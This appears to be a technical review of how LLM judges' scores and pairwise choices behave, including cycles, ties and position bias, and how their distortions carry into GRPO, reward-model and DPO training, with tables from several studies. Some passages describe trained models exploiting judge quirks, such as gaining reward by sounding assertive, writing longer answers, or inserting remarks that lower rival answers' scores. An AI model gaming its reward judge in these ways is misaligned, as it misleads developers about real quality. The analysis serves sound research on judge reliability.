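*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that pairwise choices may form a cycle because the judge switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it ranks three answers A > B > C when it focuses on accuracy, B > C > A when it focuses on clarity, and C > A > B when it focuses on brevity, each a third of the time. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times out of three.

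Published rates of cycles range from under 1% to 68%, largely because researchers count different things. Jev's choices among 80 texts formed cycles in 639 of 82,160 groups of three, or 0.8%. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the 68% in *ELSPR*. They had Qwen2.5-Max judge other models' answers and measured the share of those answers that belong to any cyclic group. They also treated verdicts that changed with the order of the answers as ties, and a few ties can link many answers into one group.

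A Bradley–Terry model needs more than a low rate of cycles to fit. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C at least as clearly as in either of those comparisons. Jev's probabilities met this condition in only 80% of the cases tested, although they favored A over C in 98%.

A third answer can change how a judge orders the other two. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one. The order of the two unchanged answers reversed in 7–11% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the prompt and in 14–17% when it came first.

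This affects benchmarks that compare every model with a single baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by win rate, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Inconsistent judging does not explain all of these differences, because chance can reorder nearly equal models and a weak baseline loses so often that it barely separates the strong ones. Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models when each pair of answers was judged in both orders.

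To fix this, they compare every model with every other and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964 after a correction for answer length, a small gain that required 190 pairings instead of 19. They also propose a tournament that pairs models of similar strength. Adding a model to a list of 20 then takes about five pairings and gives nearly the same ranking.

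### When a judge contradicts itself

*TrustJudge* compares each judge's scores from 1 to 5 with the same judge's choices on 10,800 pairs of answers. It also checks groups of five answers for cycles and for inconsistent ties, such as A tied with B and B tied with C while A beats C. The table gives the rates of inconsistency before and after the paper's repair.

| Judge | Conflicts between scores and choices, before | After | Groups of five with an inconsistency, before | After |
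| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

For scores, the repair has the judge use a 100-point scale and replaces the single integer with the probability-weighted mean. For choices, it adds up the judge's probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie over both orders of the answers and picks the outcome with the largest total.

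The rates before the repair exaggerate how often the judges contradict themselves. A pair counts as a conflict if both answers score 4 and the judge then prefers one, and such ties are bound to happen on a five-point scale. Finer scores rarely tie, so the repair would lower the rate even if it broke ties at random, because about half of the tied pairs would then match the judge's choice by chance. Most of the inconsistencies within groups also involve ties, which the original method records whenever the judge's choice differs between the two orders.

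The repaired choices matched the human-checked verdicts more often, by 1 to 7 percentage points, though breaking ties helps here too. Since the new scores seldom tie, many of the conflicts that remain after the repair are probably pairs in which the answer with the higher score loses the direct comparison. Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that neither format is always right about such pairs. The choice is less trustworthy when the winning answer is merely more polished, as is the score when the two answers score close together.

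### What each format distorts

The table assumes that the judge scores each answer in a fresh prompt or sees exactly two answers.

| | Absolute scoring | Pairwise comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level | Includes the judge's severity, which can change with its version | Gives no level unless one answer has a known standard |
| Gaps | Shrink or stretch where the judge uses the scale unevenly | Disappear if the same answer always wins; order bias shrinks them even after swapping |
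| Ties | Too many with whole numbers, few with the mean score | Too few between equal answers |
| Order | No effect from the other answer, though the order of the rubric's score descriptions matters | Favours one position, most of all in close pairs |
| Irrelevant features | Change the winner less often, perhaps partly because rounding hides small shifts | Change the winner more often, mainly when the real difference is small |

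## What each format passes on to training

When a judge scores a model's answers, developers can use each score directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. When it chooses between answers, they can fit a reward model, which learns to score the preferred answers higher, or train the model directly to write the answers the judge preferred. Developers can also turn choices into rewards by counting how many comparisons each answer wins, or turn scores into choices by treating the higher-scoring of two answers as preferred.

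### Scores as rewards

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train on such rewards. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and GRPO converts each score r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Here are five invented groups of four answers:

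| Scores | Advantages |
| --- | --- |
| 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 5, 5, 5, 6 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 70, 70, 70, 80 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 2, 2, 2, 10 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The standard deviation here divides by the number of answers. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides by one less, which gives −0.5 and +1.5 in the first four rows.

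A judge that is two points harsher, giving 5, 5, 5 and 6 instead of 7, 7, 7 and 8, produces the same advantages within the group. All the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so being stricter about code than about poems doesn't change the advantages either. The exception is a judge so harsh that most answers tie at the lowest possible score.

Stretching the scale evenly also cancels out, but a curved mapping can change which answers training reinforces. Suppose four answers have qualities of 9, 49, 49 and 100. Their mean is 51.75, so the two middle answers would get negative advantages from a perfect judge's scores. A judge that reports 10 × √q gives scores of 30, 70, 70 and 100, with a mean of 67.5, so training reinforces both middle answers.

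Compression does little harm as long as the scores stay distinct, because dividing by their small standard deviation widens the gaps again. But division can't separate tied scores. If a judge would score four answers 6.7, 6.9, 7.1 and 7.3 but has to use whole numbers, all four get a 7 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The same division turns small errors into large rewards. If four answers all deserve a 7 but the judge gives one an 8, that answer gets the same advantage as a 10 among three 2s. Random errors average out over many prompts. But if the judge consistently overrates answers that sound assertive, then when answers are equally good, training reinforces assertiveness as strongly as it would a real difference in quality. Using the mean score instead of a whole number doesn't prevent this, since scores of 7.00, 7.00, 7.00 and 7.01 also give the last answer an advantage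 of +1.73.

Developers have also seen these consequences of the formula in practice. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the problem in image generation, where reward models give similar images nearly equal scores. Dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies trivial differences into what the paper calls an "illusory advantage", which the image model learns to exploit.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies models that recommend items, using the share of respondents who named an item as the reward. In a group where only one list contains a named item, one vote out of 40 gives that list the same advantage as 40 votes would. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, went well, so the paper treats the problem as a worst case.

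One remedy is to subtract the mean but skip the division. The slip from 7 to 8 then gets a reward of +0.75, and the 10 among 2s gets +6. But compression matters again, because a judge that uses a narrow part of the scale gives weaker rewards. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, did slightly worse than GRPO in Shen and colleagues' experiments (an average of 52.9 against 54.8 on four benchmarks). It also differs from GRPO in other ways, so skipping the division may not be the reason.

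### When the judge sees the whole group

Some judges score all the answers in a group together. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a reward model that scores and ranks every candidate in one call. Each answer's score can then be affected by the other answers in the group.

A simple contrast effect would be harmless. Suppose each answer's score falls by c times the average quality of the other answers. In a group of K answers, the distance of each score from the group mean is then

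(1 + c / (K − 1)) × (quality − mean quality)

With four answers and c = 0.3, every distance grows by 10%, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change. The range part of Parducci's model only stretches or shrinks the scores in a group, so the same division removes its effect too.

The frequency effect can change which answers training reinforces. If four answers have qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 9, only the best is above the mean of 3.75. If their scores depended on rank alone, they would be evenly spaced, and the answer with quality 3 would also get a positive advantage. The ranking would stay the same, though. The order in which answers appear in the prompt is a bigger worry, because it can raise a worse answer above a better one. In Xie and Alanwar's batches of unrelated items, this order caused most of the changed decisions.

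Another problem arises when an answer affects the other answers' scores for reasons unrelated to its quality. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi et al., 2026) proves that if rewards depend on the group, GRPO in effect trains each answer to maximize its own reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. In a group of four, an answer that lowers each of the other three scores by 0.3 gains as much as if its own score had risen by 0.3. If the judge reads all four answers together, a remark in one of them such as "any answer without a date is incomplete" might lower the other scores in this way.

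Gao and colleagues tested the theory on rewards that encourage varied answers, not on judges' context effects. In one experiment, a model answering opinion surveys earned rewards for matching the distribution of human answers. With two answers per question, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time. The model's squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49, while a corrected method reduced it to 0.08. Judging each answer in a fresh prompt avoids the problem.

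### Choices as training data

To fit a reward model to choices, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces. If the judge preferred A to B, it is

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward model's number for an answer. The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability of the judge's choice. Each comparison pushes r(A) up and r(B) down, with a force equal to one minus that probability.

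The formula has no term for how clear the choice was. If A and B are equally good and have equal rewards, a forced choice of A pushes the rewards apart with a force of 0.5. If the reward model already puts A ahead by 2, another vote for A pushes them apart with a force of only 0.12. So a choice between equals can influence training more than one that confirms a large, real difference.

When the judge picks at random between equally good answers, the effects on training cancel out over many pairs, but they don't if it consistently prefers some irrelevant feature. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of equally good answers, and one answer in each pair sounds more assertive. The table shows the lead that a Bradley–Terry fit to these pairs would give the more assertive answers.

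| Treatment of ties | Assertive wins | Plain wins | Ties | Fitted lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge must choose | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.39 |
| The judge may tie, and the developer drops ties | 8 | 2 | 90 | 1.39 |
| The judge may tie, and a tie counts as half a win for each | 8 | 2 | 90 | 0.12 |

An answer that wins 80% of its comparisons on quality would get a reward lead of 1.39. A model trained against this reward model can earn the same lead just by sounding assertive. If the data contains only pairs of equally good answers, letting the judge call ties helps only if the ties stay in the data, because dropping them leaves the few biased choices and removes the evidence that the answers were equal. If the data also contains other kinds of pairs, letting the judge call ties and then dropping them would still reduce the weight of the biased choices.

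If the developer randomizes the order of the answers, position bias makes the choices noisier and shrinks all the leads, but it favours no particular feature. If one model's answers always come first, the reward model learns to favour whatever is typical of that model's answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but an answer's reward depends on how much more likely the model is to write it than before training. At the start, this reward is zero for every answer, so a forced choice between equal answers initially gets the same weight as a choice between an excellent answer and a terrible one.

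GRPO can also use choices directly, with each answer's win count as its reward. Suppose four equally good answers differ only in length, and the judge always picks the longer one. From longest to shortest, they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the same judge scored them separately and gave each a 7, all the advantages would be zero. *MatrixReward* lets the judge call a tie, which counts as half a win, so four equal answers can end up with equal rewards. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the judge to name a winner.

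Forced choices thus provide a signal for every group, even when scores would provide none. This helps when the judge can detect a real difference that its scores don't show, as GPT-5 often could. But it hurts when there is no real difference, which probably happens more often late in training, as a model's answers to the same prompt become more alike.

Win rates also can't show whether a model is improving, because they average 50% in every group. Yang and colleagues therefore use outside benchmarks to track progress.

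### Training runs that change how the judge gives verdicts

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge's format affects the trained model. They used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, with eight answers per question. Each question had a rubric with several criteria. The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models on four test sets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

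In one comparison, the judge assessed each criterion in a separate prompt or all the criteria for an answer in one prompt. Only the criteria were batched, since the judge still saw one answer at a time. Batching made the judge less accurate in seven of eight settings, but the models trained with it did worse in only ten of 16 comparisons, and usually by little. Averaged over the test sets, their scores were lower by 0.012 when the judge was Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.004 when it was GPT-OSS-20B. In a later test with a 7-billion-parameter model, each method did better on two of the four test sets.

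Ties harm training less than the formula might suggest. When Qwen2.5-3B judged the science answers of Qwen3-1.7B, batching raised the share of groups with eight equal rewards from 3% to 34%, but the trained model's scores fell by only 0.011 and 0.022 on the two science tests. When GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers without giving an explanation first, 39% of groups had equal rewards, compared with 6% when it explained first, but the trained models did equally well. These shares come from the first 80 steps of single runs. Ties may do little harm because a tied group wastes a prompt without giving the model a misleading training signal.

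Zhang and colleagues also replaced the yes/no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion, which reduced ties between answers in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, models trained with ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.011 on average, even though the judge's measured accuracy fell. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for ratings but not for yes/no verdicts, so the two accuracies aren't strictly comparable. With the weaker judge, ratings helped in only three of eight comparisons.

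### Training runs that compare scores with choices

The larger reported differences are between scores and pairwise choices. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 varied requests, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. For each request, the judge either scored eight answers on every criterion or compared every pair of them on every criterion. The same procedure combined the results into one reward per answer for both formats.

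| Benchmark | Rewards from scores | Rewards from choices | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 72.3 | 85.4 | +13.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 36.9 | 41.2 | +4.3 |
| WildBench | 60.4 | 61.8 | +1.4 |
| WritingBench | 61.8 | 63.7 | +1.9 |

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for nearly two thirds of the total gain. Like Arena-Hard, it measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a baseline. Here the same judge had supplied the training rewards, so the model may have improved, or it may have learned what this judge prefers in a comparison. Choices also required 112 judge calls per group. Asking about all the criteria in one call reduced this to 28 and lowered the average score only from 63.0 to 62.2.

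Yang and colleagues partly addressed the problem of the shared judge by adding a second one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and then had Qwen3-30B evaluate the results too. Besides scores and comparisons of every pair, they tried knockout tournaments, in which winners advance and earn points. The last column is a separate test on medical questions.

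| Reward | First epoch, training judge | Second epoch, training judge | First epoch, other judge | Medical test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 | 50.4 |
| A score per criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 | 50.6 |
| A score per criterion, each normalized first | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 | 48.2 |
| Every pair compared | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 | 51.7 |
| Tournaments, range over settings | 41.2–52.3 | 46.0–55.1 | 38.6–43.1 | 51.1–52.5 |

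Choices still lead under the other judge, so the training judge's own biases can't explain all of the lead, although the two judges may share some. But two results make the lead less certain. After two full passes through the training data, the best score-based method had caught up with comparisons of every pair. On the medical test, every tournament was within about two points of the best score-based method.

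Each result also comes from a single training run. Running each group's tournament four times instead of three changed one result from 52.3 to 46.3, which suggests that differences of several points can arise by chance. Comparing every pair took 89 hours, while the score-based methods took 11 on average.

How developers turn choices into rewards also matters. Wang and colleagues' *RRC* experiments used the same human preferences to train Llama-3.1-8B with three different rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the model won 27.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. It won 30.5% after training with a Bradley–Terry reward model, 31.4% when the reward was a comparison model's probability of preferring the answer to one reference answer, and 36.4% when the reward was the number of wins against the other sampled answers.

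Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a comparison model's probabilities often become extreme after it has reasoned about the answers, which makes them a poor measure of how much the answers differ. Counting wins over several opponents gives a more graded reward. The gain didn't extend to every test. On MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, the model trained on win counts scored 54.4%, down from 55.4% before that training.

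*GOPO* (2026) converts the scores within each group to ranks and uses only the ranks. It reports higher rewards than GRPO throughout training. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, however, GOPO averaged 53.5 and GRPO 54.8, so discarding the sizes of the differences between scores doesn't reliably help.

None of these runs tested whether forced choices made a model more assertive, as the Bradley–Terry calculation would predict. The closest evidence is about answer length and comes from *TrustJudge*, which used scores to pick the preferred answers for DPO. The scores were either whole numbers from 1 to 5 or probability-weighted means on a 100-point scale. The finer scores raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.9% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.1% to 18.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting for answer length shrank the gains to 1.4 and 1.7 points, about the size of the sampling error for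 805 questions. Much of what the finer scores passed on may therefore have been a preference for longer answers.
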